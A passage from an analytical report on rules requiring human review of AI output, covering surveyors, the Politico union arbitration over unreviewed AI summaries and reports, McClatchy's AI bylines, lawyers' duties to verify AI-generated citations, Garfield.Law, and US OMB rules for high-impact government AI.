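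The written decision on reliability would have helped the client only if its author had acted on it. RICS requires her to state whether each concern could be reduced, but doesn't expressly require her to reduce it. She could have written that the tool might invent references and that looking up each source would expose any invented ones, then signed without looking up any. The client would still have received the false references, though the file would have made the negligence easier to prove.

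Naming a responsible person would mainly have recorded who signed. Deloitte had already trained its team to check AI output against source materials, and according to its September account, someone did review the output. The AI register, the risk register and the questions to suppliers would also have documented a risk the firm already knew about. RICS could strengthen the written decision by requiring surveyors to list the sources they checked the output against.

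If Deloitte had told DEWR in advance that AI had completed the citations, the footnotes would still have contained errors, but DEWR's staff might have spent 1 July checking that the books existed as well as that the links worked.

### Discipline, insurance and negligence claims

The standard sets no fixed penalty for a breach, and RICS's guidance on it mentions no disciplinary case so far. However, RICS takes its standards into account when deciding whether a member acted appropriately and competently, and expects that courts will probably do the same. CMS's *RICS introduces mandatory AI standard for surveyors* (2026), a law firm's note for insurers, predicts that the standard will inform how courts assess negligence claims. A surveyor will find it easier to defend an honest mistake with a well-reasoned decision on file. If there is no decision on file, the surveyor will also have to explain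 a breach of the standard.

The effects on insurance have been modest. The minimum policy wording RICS sets for its members' insurance doesn't exclude AI used to support normal business. RICS reports that insurers increasingly require firms to use business versions of AI tools, which protect data better than the public versions. A firm that develops and sells its own AI tools should get its insurer to approve this and to extend the policy's definition of professional services to cover the tools.

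Clients can also protect themselves through the contract. Rishniw could ask for the A$97,587 back because, as she told Deloitte, the final payment depended on the report meeting professional quality standards.

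## News publishers: the Politico arbitration

Unlike Deloitte's client, someone who reads a false news item rarely has a contract to rely on, so rules on human review in newsrooms tend to come from publishers, press regulators and unions. In November 2025 an arbitrator found that Politico, an American political news company, had broken its contract with its journalists by publishing AI output without human oversight. The award does not appear to be public, and most of what outsiders know about it comes from the union that won the case and from short quotations in the press.

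### What the contract requires

The PEN Guild represents journalists at Politico and its energy and environment title, E&E News. It is part of a regional union, the Washington-Baltimore News Guild (2024), whose signed contract with Politico runs from 1 February 2024 to 31 January 2027. Two of the contract's rules on AI mattered in the arbitration.

Under the notice rule, Politico may adopt new AI technology but must tell the union at least 60 days beforehand if the technology "will materially and substantively impact" journalists' duties or may lead to layoffs. During the 60 days the union can demand "effects bargaining", which is negotiation over how a decision affects staff, not over the decision itself. If the talks fail, Politico may go ahead with its final proposal, so the union can delay a new tool for about two months but can't veto it.

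The oversight rule has no such time limit. It applies when Politico or its employees use AI to assist their newsgathering, which includes "the collection, organization, recording or maintenance of information". Such use must comply with Politico's standards of journalistic ethics and "involve human oversight", according to the wording given in MediaPost's *AI Fail*.

That phrase doesn't specify who must oversee the AI, whether they must do so before publication, or what record they should keep. An editor who approved every item would satisfy it, and an editor who watched the output and could take it down might too. The contract also sets no fixed penalty for violations. The union has to file a grievance and, if management doesn't resolve it, go to arbitration.

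The contract otherwise leaves Politico sole discretion over what it publishes and how. But it makes the company's right to introduce new technology subject to the AI provisions, so Politico couldn't rely on its editorial freedom alone.

### Live summaries and instant reports

In August 2024, Politico's homepage began showing AI-written summaries of the Democratic National Convention while it was under way. It later did the same for the vice-presidential debate. Futurism reports that staff had one hour's warning of the change. The summaries contained invented quotes and misspelled names, and used the terms "illegal immigrant" and "criminal migrants", which broke Politico's language rules. According to NewsGuild's *PEN Guild Heads to Arbitration Today Over POLITICO’s AI Violations* (2025), one summary also misattributed political actions. Politico removed errors without the correction notice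 its standards call for.

Accounts differ on whether editors checked the summaries. The union says the arbitrator found that the summaries went out with no human editing and outside the normal publishing system. MediaPost describes the tool, known internally as LETO, as subject to editorial control but so fast that editors could barely keep up. Even by MediaPost's account, the editors were at best on the loop, able to remove a false quote only after it had appeared at the top of the homepage on one of the busiest political nights of the year.

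The other product was the Capitol AI Report-Builder, which Politico launched in March 2025 with the company CapitolAI. Subscribers to Politico Pro, a premium policy news service, typed in a topic and received a report of about 500 words. Each report had a headline and cited articles by Politico's journalists, but no editor reviewed them.

*Politico's AI tool spits out made-up slop, union says* (Tani, 2025) describes several faulty outputs from the tool. One referred to the "potential overturning" of *Roe v. Wade*, the abortion ruling that the Supreme Court overturned in 2022. Politico had broken the news that the court was about to do so. Staff also asked the tool what two nonexistent groups, the Basket Weavers Guild and the League of Left-Handed Plumbers, were lobbying Congress about. It answered that the basket weavers were worried about data privacy, with a numbered citation, and that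 the plumbers supported a tax deduction for tips.

I think the tool's more ordinary mistakes are stronger evidence than the basket weavers, which got the most attention. Staff invented the basket weavers' lobby group to trip up the tool, and few subscribers would ask about it. But a subscriber might well ask about President Biden's oil policies. Futurism reports that when Ariel Wittenberg, who chairs the PEN Guild, did so, every policy in the tool's report was one of Trump's.

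### Politico's defence

Politico argued that newsroom standards did not apply to Report-Builder because the tool lay outside the newsroom. Joe Schatz, its deputy editor-in-chief, said at the arbitration hearing on 11 July 2025 that product and engineering teams had built the tool and that editorial workers did not review its output. *Politico editors say AI tests shouldn’t be held to editorial standards* (Roush, 2025) also reports that Schatz was asked whether he would publish some of the faulty reports as articles. He said he would not, because their content "does not reflect reality".

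Part of this defence is circular, because if a lack of editorial review exempted a product from the newsroom's standards, a publisher could avoid a duty to review AI output by never reviewing it. The point about who built the tool is stronger, since a union contract covers a defined group of employees and Politico's engineers mostly work elsewhere in the company. But the oversight rule applies to AI used "by Politico or its employees", whatever their department. A better argument for Politico would have been that the tool did no newsgathering, since it only rearranged articles that reporters had already written.

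Management came close to this when it compared Report-Builder to a search engine for Politico's existing coverage. It also told Tani that subscribers had asked for customisable summaries, that the tool was in beta testing and that early users were "thrilled". Its product team had corrected some of the errors that journalists pointed out, including the one about *Roe v. Wade*. The comparison with a search engine is only partly right, because a search engine sends the reader to an article that an editor has checked, while Report-Builder wrote new sentences, which contained the errors.

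Most of what has been published about management's defence of the live summaries comes from its opponents. According to workers who spoke to Reiber (2025) for *AI in Court*, an article on a socialist labour site, Politico at first called the summaries "just transcripts" and argued that the tool didn't affect reporters' jobs because reporters don't transcribe speeches. TokenRing (2025) adds that management denied the summaries were newsgathering. Both claims are hard to reconcile with what appeared on the homepage, because deciding which parts of a convention speech matter and summarising them in a few sentences is a large part of a political reporter's work on the night.

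The union also had to explain why accuracy was a labour issue, not only an editorial one. Amos Laor, the regional union's general counsel, argued that a publication's ethical standards affect its journalists' reputations, their relationship with readers and their ability to do their jobs. Report-Builder is a clear example, because it attached reporters' bylined work to claims they had never made.

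### The award of November 2025

The arbitrator ruled for the union on 26 November 2025. According to NewsGuild's *POLITICO journalists win landmark arbitration on AI protections* (2025), he found that Politico had launched both products without the notice, bargaining or human oversight the contract required. He wrote that AI, as Politico had used it, "cannot yet rival the hallmarks of human output", by which he meant accuracy and reliability. Techdirt's *Politico’s Union Journalists Win Key Ruling In Battle Against Lazy, Undercooked AI* quotes him calling some of Report-Builder's material "erroneous and even absurd".

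The arbitrator must have rejected the argument that the tools were outside the contract, since he found that Politico broke the oversight rule. The passages that the union and the press have quoted don't show how he reasoned about newsgathering, which is what other publishers' lawyers would most want to know. His reading wouldn't bind those publishers anyway, because an arbitrator's award generally binds only the parties to it.

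The breach didn't depend on the arbitrator's remark about accuracy, although that is the most quoted part of the award. The contract required human oversight whether or not the AI made mistakes, so a later tool with a much lower error rate would need it too. The arbitrator found that neither product had any human review, so he didn't need to decide how much would have been enough. The award, as described so far, doesn't settle whether it would count if an editor read one in twenty of a future Politico tool's reports after delivery.

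### The shutdown

Politico's chief executive, Goli Sheikholeslami, and its global editor-in-chief, John Harris, told staff in a memo that they respected the decision and would honour their commitments under the contract. Most of the memo, which Ponsford (2025) prints in full in *Politico journalists fight back over AI tools that published ‘glaring errors’*, is about competition from AI news products and the need to adapt quickly. They wrote that Politico does "not plan on being left behind". Mathias Döpfner, chief executive of Politico's owner, the German publisher Axel Springer, had said that employees need to explain themselves only if they *didn't* use AI.

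The two sides then spent months negotiating a remedy. According to NewsGuild's *VICTORY*, Politico agreed in May 2026 to shut down Report-Builder and not to bring back the live summaries. Politico does not seem to have explained the agreement publicly, so one can only guess at its reasons. It could have cured the failure to give notice by giving notice and waiting 60 days, but oversight would have been a continuing expense. Subscribers pay for instant reports, and waiting for an editor would delay them, so closing the tool may have been cheaper than supervising it.

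The contract was slow to protect readers. The union filed its first grievance, over the convention summaries, in August 2024, and the agreement came 21 months later. Report-Builder launched in the meantime and was apparently still available to subscribers when Politico agreed to close it, about six months after the award. The union's announcement mentions no payment to journalists or to the subscribers who received false reports.

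The contract expires in January 2027, so both sides will soon have a chance to rewrite the oversight rule. They could look at the digital publisher Ziff Davis, whose union reached a tentative agreement in July 2024. Nieman Lab reports that the Ziff Davis contract allows AI-generated content only at human direction and "with the editorial review of human beings with editing responsibilities". This clause applies whenever generative AI creates the content, so the parties don't have to argue over whether the work is newsgathering, and it requires a reviewer whose job is editing. Under that clause, Schatz's point that editorial workers never saw the reports would have been an admission of a violation.

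### Impress: review before publication

Impress, a British press regulator that publishers join voluntarily, has a stricter rule than Politico's contract. Its Standards Code requires human review of every use of AI that leads to the publication of journalistic content. Its best practice note on applying this rule says that AI-generated news must always have human editorial review before publication (Impress, 2025). Unlike the Code, the note does not bind Impress's members, but a publisher that can show it considered the note carefully may find it easier to defend itself against a complaint.

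Impress advises journalists to treat an AI tool like an unverified anonymous source. It also advises them to make a note at the time when they use one to research serious allegations or generate controversial content. The note could record the date, the tool, the prompt and the person who approved the final text. Politico's oversight rule has no similar provision.

The live summaries would clearly have breached a rule like this. It is less certain that Report-Builder would have. Politico could have argued that a report for a single subscriber isn't "published", or isn't journalism, which would have reopened the dispute over the tool's status in different terms.

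Impress also says publishers should label AI-generated material in proportion to its significance, even if a person has reviewed it. EU law, by contrast, exempts AI-generated text from its labelling duty if a person has reviewed it and someone holds editorial responsibility. One label Impress suggests is a byline naming the journalist who oversaw the use of AI.

### McClatchy: a reporter's name on AI text

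Bylines of roughly this kind have caused a dispute at McClatchy, an American newspaper chain that includes the *Miami Herald* and the *Sacramento Bee*. Its Content Scaling Agent uses Claude to repackage reporters' articles at different lengths for different audiences. The *Centre Daily Times*, a small Pennsylvania daily, was an early test site. Straight Arrow (2026) reports that the paper's AI versions carried a generic "AI staff" byline until February 2026, when it began putting reporters' names on them. For example, a bulleted piece about a closed military museum carried the reporter Josh Moyer's name and the label "produced with AI assistance".

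People check this tool's output, unlike Report-Builder's. McClatchy presents the tool as a way to save time and reach new audiences, but reporters say they have lost time fixing the errors it introduces. Their complaint is partly about control. If a reporter can correct an AI version but can't keep her name off it, she takes the blame for any errors she missed, much as in Elish's moral crumple zone. RICS also puts a named professional behind each material AI output, but the surveyor decides whether the output is reliable enough to use.

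Politico's journalists have limited protection because their contract forbids the company to use an employee's byline over the employee's protest. The company can still publish the text without the name, and the right would have done little about Report-Builder, which cited reporters' articles without claiming that the reporters had written the report.

All seven reporters at the *Centre Daily Times* asked McClatchy in May 2026 to recognise their union. Their priorities included control over bylines on AI-produced content. McClatchy did not respond to Straight Arrow's requests for comment. Kelly McBride, a media ethicist at the Poynter Institute, a journalism non-profit, thought the company had given its writers too little say over AI but called unionising a "blunt instrument" that could backfire in a small newsroom. She and her colleagues have written a model policy that instead recommends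 newsroom AI committees and human verification of all AI-generated content. A publisher can adopt or drop that policy without a union.

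## Lawyers: the duty to verify and the first authorised AI law firm

Politico's journalists had to bargain for a rule on AI, but lawyers in England and Wales already owed duties to clients and courts that cover work done with it. Those duties establish who is responsible for a mistake but not how closely a lawyer must check the work. That gap matters most at a firm like Garfield.Law, where software does nearly all the drafting.

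### How older duties became a duty to check

The leading English decision is the High Court's *Ayinde, R (on the application of) v The London Borough of Haringey* (2025). Frederick Ayinde wanted the council to house him while it reviewed its decision that he had no priority need. His barrister, Sarah Forey, who was still in training, cited five cases that did not exist. One had the reference number of a real case about a charity's business rates. She also wrote that the council had to house him during the review, although the statute only permits it to.

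Forey denied using AI. The judges thought that either she had included fake cases deliberately or she had used AI and her denial was untrue. They could state the general duty without deciding which. Lawyers who use AI for legal research must check the results against authoritative sources, such as the National Archives' database of judgments or the official law reports, before relying on them in advice or in court. Lawyers who rely on someone else's AI research have the same duty, just as they would be responsible for a trainee's work.

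The professional rules cited in the judgment don't mention AI. The duty to check follows from general rules, shown here in the version that binds solicitors.

| Existing duty | What it requires when AI has helped |
|---|---|
| Give clients a competent service | Check the research before advising on it |
| Supervise other people's work and remain accountable for it | Find out whether a junior used AI, and review the result |
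| Do not mislead the court, and put forward only arguments that are properly arguable | Make sure each case exists and supports the point |

A lawyer who cites an invented case in the belief that it is real isn't lying, but still breaches the duty of competence, because AI tools are now well known to invent cases and failing to look them up is incompetent. The ban on misleading the court covers worse conduct, which for barristers includes recklessness as well as deliberate deceit. An earlier judge had found that Forey included the cases "not caring whether they existed or not".

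The more culpable the lawyer's state of mind, the heavier the penalty. A court can order a negligent lawyer to pay the costs that the mistake caused. Contempt of court, which carries up to two years in prison, applies only if the lawyer knew the material was false or did not honestly believe it was true. The High Court said that a public reprimand will rarely be enough by itself, and that a lawyer who cites false cases should usually expect to be referred to the regulator. It found that Forey's conduct met the threshold for contempt proceedings but chose not to start them, partly because a summary hearing could not easily settle the disputed facts.

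Forey and Haringey Law Centre, the charity that had instructed her, each had to pay the council £2,000. The centre had never checked whether the cases its barristers cited were genuine. When the council's solicitor reported that he could not find five of the cited cases, the centre dismissed the problem as "cosmetic errors". The judges cleared the paralegal who had sent that reply, because she had passed every question to her supervising solicitor or to Forey and had followed the solicitor's instructions.

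The judges also told heads of chambers and managing partners to take "practical and effective measures" to ensure their lawyers understand these duties. In future cases of this kind, the court may ask whether those leaders took such measures.

### The warning notice of August 2026

The Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA), which regulates solicitors and law firms in England and Wales, received 42 reports of possible AI misuse between July 2025 and July 2026, according to the Law Gazette (2026). The figure counts reports rather than findings of misuse, and several investigations are still open. On 17 August 2026 the SRA responded with a formal warning to the profession, *Misuse of AI* (2026).

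The notice applies the duties in the table to AI and creates no new rule. It states that reliance on an AI output would not be a suitable defence for a lawyer who puts false citations before a court. Solicitors should be sure that every case they cite is genuine and relevant, has a verifiable citation and advances the argument. Anyone who fails to have proper regard to the notice risks disciplinary action.

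Supervisors may be liable too, as Pinsent Masons, one of Britain's larger law firms, found in 2026. In *Cork v Smith*, a judge questioned a citation in one of the firm's documents. The junior associate responsible replied with a second AI-generated explanation, which was also inaccurate. The Law Gazette reports that the lawyers in charge of the case did not know the associate had used AI. The firm apologised and referred itself to the SRA. A supervisor who doesn't know that AI produced a document has no reason to check it for the mistakes AI tends to make.

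The SRA doesn't say how much checking is enough. It sets standards and leaves firms to decide how to meet them. A legal note on Mondaq (2026) lists the extent of checking among the questions the notice leaves unanswered. The notice also doesn't require a record like the surveyors' written decision on reliability, although solicitors must be able to justify their decisions if the SRA asks.

A law firm could follow all the advice on citations and still send out bad work. Rafael Patron, who chairs a committee of Italy's association of AI professionals, gives an example in Legal Futures' *AI in law firms* (2026). A trainee uses AI to draft a research note on whether a claim is out of time. All six cases in it are real, so the partner finds the conclusion convincing and signs. But the note may be based on a misreading of the facts or apply the wrong test. Patron argues that a junior's own draft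 usually shows where the junior was unsure, through a hedged sentence or a thin paragraph, whereas an AI draft reads as finished throughout.

He cites two counts of court cases involving confirmed or suspected AI fabrications, one with 81 entries for the UK and one with 2,149 worldwide. Both probably miss many cases. Neither covers advice that was wrong but properly cited, since nobody compiles a list of that. Patron would have supervisors sort tasks by how much harm an error would do. A covering letter would get an ordinary read against the file, but someone would have to test the reasoning in a note that determines whether a client sues. The SRA also asks for a "proportionate, risk-based approach", which is compatible with this but much less specific.

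### Illinois: a waiver for mass data

The Illinois Attorney Registration and Disciplinary Commission (ARDC), which investigates misconduct by the state's lawyers, has published a model AI policy for law firms. Its general rule is stricter than anything in the SRA's notice. Anyone who uses an AI tool must ensure that all its output is "meticulously reviewed, validated, and edited as necessary" before they finalise it.

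The next clause allows the managing partner to waive that rule case by case where full review would reduce the value of the tool. The model policy's example is searching or summarising large datasets that people could not reasonably validate.

The time needed to review every document supports the waiver. If a company in a lawsuit has 200,000 emails, a lawyer who spent one minute on each would need about 3,300 hours, or more than a year and a half of full-time work. An AI tool might mark 10,000 of them as relevant, and lawyers could read those. But to find every relevant email that the tool missed, they would have to read the other 190,000, which is the work that the firm bought the tool to avoid.

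Sampling is the obvious compromise. If lawyers read 1,500 of the rejected emails, chosen at random, and find nothing relevant, they can be about 95% confident that no more than 0.2% of the rejected emails are relevant. That would take 25 hours and could still miss up to 380 relevant emails, one of which could decide the case. The Illinois clause's main weakness is that it does not require even a sample, so a managing partner could waive full review and put nothing in its place.

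The firm must obtain the client's informed written consent where it "cannot reasonably exercise full professional responsibility" for the output. A large company with its own lawyers may be able to judge that risk, but most individuals would be accepting a risk they cannot measure.

The same reasoning would not excuse a firm from checking citations. A court filing might cite twenty cases, and a lawyer can confirm in a few minutes that each one exists, while an invented case can ruin the filing. The High Court makes a similar distinction, describing AI as useful for managing large disclosure exercises but warning that freely available chatbots cannot do reliable legal research.

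### California's Senate Bill 574

California has put the duty to verify into a statute, Senate Bill 574. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Under the enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 574* (2026), "[a]n attorney shall not delegate the practice of law to generative artificial intelligence."

The law defines neither "delegate" nor "the practice of law". Mondaq's *California Enacts Rules Governing Lawyers’ Use Of Generative AI* (2026) suggests a reasonable reading that AI may help with research, drafting and document review so long as the lawyer supplies the legal judgement. On that reading, the law allows firms built around AI, but a lawyer who only signs what the software produces would risk violating it.

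Lawyers who use generative AI must also take reasonable steps to verify its output and correct any errors, and they must disclose its use to the court for all documents they submit. The verification duty has no exception for mass data, although "reasonable steps" might include sampling. Arnold & Porter's *California's New AI Law* (2026) notes that AI summaries of thousands of documents may later be used in a court filing, so an unchecked error in a summary can reach the judge.

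Another part of the law applies whether or not the lawyer used AI. No paper filed in a California court may contain a citation that "an attorney responsible for submitting the pleading has not personally verified". According to the law firm commentary on Mondaq, this means the lawyer can't rely solely on a colleague's check.

The legislature softened this rule before passing it. An earlier draft required the lawyer to have "personally read and verified" each citation, according to Farella Braun + Martel's *SB 574 Advances*. Without the word "read", a lawyer might argue that confirming a case exists and is still good law is enough. That argument would be risky in federal court. WilmerHale's *California Adopts Law To Impose New Guardrails On Attorneys And Arbitrators* (2026) reports that in 2026 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, warned lawyers to read everything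 they cite. The court sanctioned lawyers who had filed invented cases and then denied using AI, and stressed that the sanctions were not for using AI.

A court can penalise a lawyer, and usually the lawyer's firm, for breaking the citation rule. But a lawyer who withdraws or corrects the filing within 21 days of receiving an opponent's motion for sanctions avoids this penalty. A careless lawyer could therefore leave the checking to the other side, as effectively happened in *Ayinde*. The duties on AI output have no penalty of their own, so the State Bar, which licenses and regulates the state's lawyers, will presumably enforce them.

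### Garfield.Law and its safeguards

In May 2025 the SRA authorised Garfield.Law, the first firm in England and Wales to provide regulated legal services purely through AI. It helps people and businesses recover debts of up to £10,000 in the small claims court. Commercial litigator Philip Young and quantum physicist Daniel Long founded it after Young saw his brother-in-law, a plumber, struggle to get customers to pay.

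Legal Futures' *SRA authorises first AI-only law firm* describes how Garfield works. The client uploads an unpaid invoice and any contract. Garfield checks whether the claim is still within the time limit and whether a company that owes the money is solvent, then offers to write a polite reminder for £2 or a formal letter before action for £7.50. If the debtor doesn't pay, Garfield can issue a claim, answer the defence and prepare the papers for trial.

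The SRA spent eight months examining the firm before approving it. The SRA lists several safeguards, which deal with different risks.

Garfield cannot suggest cases to cite, so it should not produce the kind of citation error Forey made. Clients lose fairly little from this restriction, because small debt claims usually depend on facts, such as whether the customer received the goods. But a system that never mentions a case could still misdescribe a statute, as Forey also did, or misread a contract clause.

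Garfield doesn't send a letter or file a claim until the client approves it. This puts a human in the loop, but usually a businessperson rather than a lawyer.

The SRA required more oversight of claims in the early phase so that problems would come to light while the firm had few clients. Its announcement does not give the length of this phase or the error rate that would justify ending it.

**Named, SRA-regulated solicitors are accountable** for all of the system's outputs and for anything that goes wrong, and the firm must carry insurance. Young is both the named solicitor and the firm's compliance officer. He helped design the system and can change it, so he has far more control over the errors he answers for than a McClatchy reporter has over errors in an AI version of her article that carries her name.

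In the American Arbitration Association's *Garfield Law*, an interview from August 2025, the founders say that, as a further safeguard, conventional software with fixed rules controls what the language models may do. It enforces the £10,000 limit and the time limits for claims, for example, so no language model has to judge whether a claim meets them. The team also has Garfield simulate clients, some with a valid debt and some without, to see where it goes wrong. Fixed rules work well for questions with definite answers, but they can do less when Garfield has to draft a reply to a debtor who says the work was shoddy.

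### Does a lawyer still read every document?

When Garfield launched, Young personally checked all its output. He told Legal Futures that he planned to move to a "risk-based sampling approach" once he was confident in the results. Utah has adopted the same progression from full review to sampling for AI prescription renewals. The Law Gazette observed that checking everything would not be viable if the system became popular. In August 2025, the hosts of the American Arbitration Association interview still introduced Young as the person who reviews all the platform's outputs.

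Garfield does not seem to have said publicly whether it has since moved to sampling. In June 2026, Robbie (2026) wrote in *AI law firm wins court case in legal profession first* that Garfield had won a case "without a single lawyer overseeing the pre-trial work". This is hard to reconcile with Young's account, unless the firm had changed its practice by then. But the statement may mean only that no lawyer drafted the documents, so it is weak evidence that nobody at Garfield read them.

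The number of documents alone had probably not forced Garfield to change how it reviewed them by mid-2026. Slaughter and May's *First court case win for AI powered law firm* gives Garfield's own figures of more than 600 claims started and over £500,000 recovered or resolved in just over a year. If each claim produced ten documents, that would be roughly 22 documents per working day. A solicitor who spent five minutes on each could read a day's documents in under two hours. With ten times as many claims, the reading would take about 18 hours a day, which the firm could hardly afford when it charges £2 for a reminder letter.

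The firm's choice of documents to sample will matter as much as the number it samples. A wrong date in a reminder letter does little harm, but a mistake in a defence to a counterclaim can cost the client more than the original debt, so under a sensible risk-based plan a solicitor would keep reading every such defence. Garfield has not published its sampling criteria.

### The win at Wandsworth

Garfield won a trial for the first time on 14 May 2026, at Wandsworth County Court. The client, Tamires Camal Taquidir, was a freelancer who had not been paid for human resources work she did for a hospitality business. According to Computer Weekly's *Artificial intelligence-based law firm wins in court* (2026), she used Garfield to write to the business, issue the claim and prepare the witness statements and trial bundle. The business hired solicitors and brought a counterclaim, which she also fought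 with Garfield's help.

Human barristers represented both Taquidir and the business at the trial. Garfield instructed Taquidir's junior barrister shortly beforehand. The Law Society of Ireland's *First litigation win for AI law firm* names the barrister as Dominic Li. After three hours, the court awarded Taquidir £7,000 and dismissed the counterclaim. She had paid Garfield about £400 in fees.

The result is encouraging because the other side had lawyers with good reason to look for mistakes in Garfield's documents. But it is one case, and Taquidir may simply have had a strong claim. A qualified lawyer, Li, also worked on the case before the judge heard it, although he joined late.

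Most small debts never get that far. When a debtor ignores a claim, Garfield can exchange data directly with the court's computer system to apply for default judgment, which is a win without a trial. Neither an opposing lawyer nor a barrister will have read the documents in such a case. If Garfield's solicitors start reading only a sample, the client will be the only person who has reviewed the claim in many of these cases.

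### Can a client's approval replace a lawyer's review?

Clients have some of what a meaningful review requires. They have authority, because nothing goes out unless they approve it. They usually have time, since they have only their own claim to review. They also know the facts better than any lawyer. A plumber will notice if Garfield has the wrong invoice date or has left out a part payment. Garfield helps by showing clients the information it has extracted from their documents and letting them correct it.

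Clients usually lack legal competence. If the plumber's customer refused to pay because the job ran late and damaged a floor, Garfield might draft a reply that expresses regret for the delay and says the plumber will "cover any reasonable repair". The plumber might approve it because it sounds polite and every fact in it is true, but a solicitor would see that it offers to pay for the floor.

Young describes the division of labour in much the same way. He told the American Arbitration Association that the client supplies the facts and the lawyer supplies the arguments and presentation, and he compared Garfield's approval step to his old firm's practice of checking drafts with the client. The comparison is partly fair, but at his old firm the client's approval was in addition to legal review. A lawyer had written the draft, and often a more senior one had revised it, before the client saw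 it.

The duty to the court is a further obstacle. A client who wants her money has little reason to object to a letter that overstates her case, so she is poorly placed to protect the debtor or the judge from it, as solicitors must. In *Al-Haroun*, decided together with *Ayinde*, a solicitor had relied on legal research supplied by his own client, some of which was false, and his reliance on the client did not excuse him. The SRA's terms for Garfield are consistent with that, since the firm's solicitors remain responsible for every output a client approves.

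A lay client's approval therefore checks the facts and gives permission to proceed, but it can't replace a lawyer's review of the law. Garfield's fixed rules and its ban on case law reduce the legal review each document needs, though review is still needed where the software has to make an argument, as it did when Taquidir's opponent brought a counterclaim.

Young says that law firms make up a sizeable share of Garfield's users and use it to recover debts owed to them or their clients. Unlike a lay client, a solicitor who reads a draft before clicking "approve" can judge the law in it as well as the facts.

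## US government agencies: high-impact AI rules, waivers and Oregon's sign-off

US agencies use AI to help with some decisions about federal benefits, visas and jobs. Applicants must deal with whichever agency handles their case, whereas a creditor who doesn't trust Garfield can hire another firm. *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), usually called M-25-21, requires human oversight of the uses with the most serious effects. It is a memorandum from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that sets management rules for the executive branch. Unlike an English solicitor's responsibility, which covers all the firm's work, OMB's safeguards apply only to "high-impact AI", so an agency must first decide whether a tool qualifies.

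### What makes AI high-impact

OMB calls AI high-impact when its output "serves as a principal basis" for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on certain interests. These include a person's civil rights, privacy, health, safety, and access to employment, housing, credit or critical government services, as well as critical infrastructure and sensitive government assets.

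An agency therefore has to ask what the decision affects and how much it depends on the AI output. The second question is usually harder. Suppose an agency uses AI to help process housing loan applications. If the system gives each applicant a risk score and officers reject everyone above 70, the score is clearly a principal basis for the rejections. If the system only finds the applicant's tax return in a 90-page file, and an officer reads the return and decides, it probably isn't. A system that summarises the file for an officer who rarely opens it is somewhere in between.

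OMB doesn't define "principal basis", but it refers to "a" principal basis rather than "the" principal basis, so a decision can have more than one. It also states that a use can be high-impact "whether there is or is not human oversight", so an agency can't remove the label simply by adding a reviewer.

OMB presumes that AI is high-impact in fifteen categories of use, including diagnosing patients, identifying criminal suspects, assessing foreign nationals who want to enter the country, deciding who keeps a benefit, and screening job applicants. M-25-21 does not cover national security systems, and intelligence agencies need not follow its safeguards for high-impact AI.

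### The minimum practices

Agencies must follow seven "minimum risk management practices" for high-impact AI. Before launch, an agency must test the system under realistic conditions and write an impact assessment covering its purpose, data, costs and likely effects on privacy and civil rights. Someone in the agency who did not help develop the system reviews the assessment, and an official signs to accept the risk. After launch, the agency must monitor the system for harmful effects and, where appropriate, give users and the public a way to comment.

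The other practices are training, oversight and appeal. Agencies must train the people who operate the system to interpret its output, act on it and manage the risks. The training should be specific to the system and how the agency uses it.

Agencies must also ensure human oversight, intervention and accountability "suitable for high-impact use cases". OMB lets them decide what is suitable and doesn't specify whether a person must approve each decision, how long the review should take or what the reviewer should record. It accepts that nobody can approve each action of an automatic safety device that has to respond immediately, although the agency must still decide who oversees it. A human on the loop could therefore be enough for some systems.

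Agencies must give people affected by AI-enabled decisions a timely human review and a chance to appeal, "when appropriate". They may use an existing appeals process. This practice lets a rejected applicant explain her circumstances to a person. But none of the seven practices requires the agency to tell her that it used AI, so she may not know to challenge a faulty score.

An agency that doesn't comply must safely stop using the AI. M-25-21 sets no other penalty and creates no rights for the public, so the applicant could sue the agency only under another law.

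Most of this framework predates the Trump administration. Friedler and Selbst (2025), in *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda*, compare M-25-21 with the memo it replaced, M-24-10, which the Biden administration issued in March 2024 and which Friedler had helped to prepare. The new memo kept the minimum practices, the rule that agencies must comply or stop, and a list of presumed uses. It merged two categories, "rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting" AI, into one. It also gave less priority to bias and equity, and removed voting infrastructure and many uses in education from the presumed list. The "principal basis" test isn't new either, according to FedScoop's *Fewer than 1% of HHS’s AI uses are ‘high impact.’*

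### Determinations, pilots and waivers

An agency can avoid some or all of the minimum practices in three ways.

The first is a determination that a use presumed to be high-impact doesn't meet the definition, so none of the seven practices applies to it. An official must explain the determination in writing to the agency's chief AI officer, who can overrule it at any time. The agency must publish a summary of the determination and the reasons for it.

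**Pilot programmes** are exempt from the minimum practices if they are limited in scale and duration and the chief AI officer certifies them, though the agency should still follow the practices "where practicable". People should be able to opt out where possible. OMB doesn't say how large or long a pilot may be.

A waiver exempts a high-impact system from one or more of the required practices, but the system still counts as high-impact. To grant one, the chief AI officer must assess the specific system and find that following the practice would increase overall risks to safety or rights, or would create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The officer can't delegate this decision, must renew it every year and must report it to OMB within 30 days. The agency must also publish a summary.

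These conditions are fairly strong on paper. Their weakness is that OMB also expects the chief AI officer, who decides on waivers, to promote AI within the agency, which gives the officer a reason to want the project to go ahead. This makes publication and reports to OMB more important.

The chief AI officer of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) may waive any requirement in a DHS directive that took effect in September 2026, including its bans on certain uses, according to FedScoop's *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy* (2026). One of those bans covers improper large-scale surveillance. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, objected that the officer could waive that ban without independent review, public notice or an expiry date.

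A DHS waiver must be consistent with law and government-wide policy, so DHS should still have to meet OMB's conditions to waive one of OMB's minimum practices. Protections that DHS adopted for itself are at greater risk, because M-25-21 may have no equivalent.

### What agencies reported around the April 2026 deadline

Most agencies must publish an inventory of their AI uses each year. OMB's combined inventory for 2025 lists about 3,600 uses, including pilots and retired systems but excluding defence and intelligence, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. Agencies classed roughly 430 of these (12%) as high-impact. They determined that another 110 uses presumed to be high-impact were not.

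The proportions varied widely between departments.

| Department | Share of listed AI uses classed as high-impact, 2025 |
|---|---|
| Veterans Affairs | 59% |
| Justice | 36% |
| Homeland Security | 23% |
| Health and Human Services | Under 1% (2 of nearly 450) |

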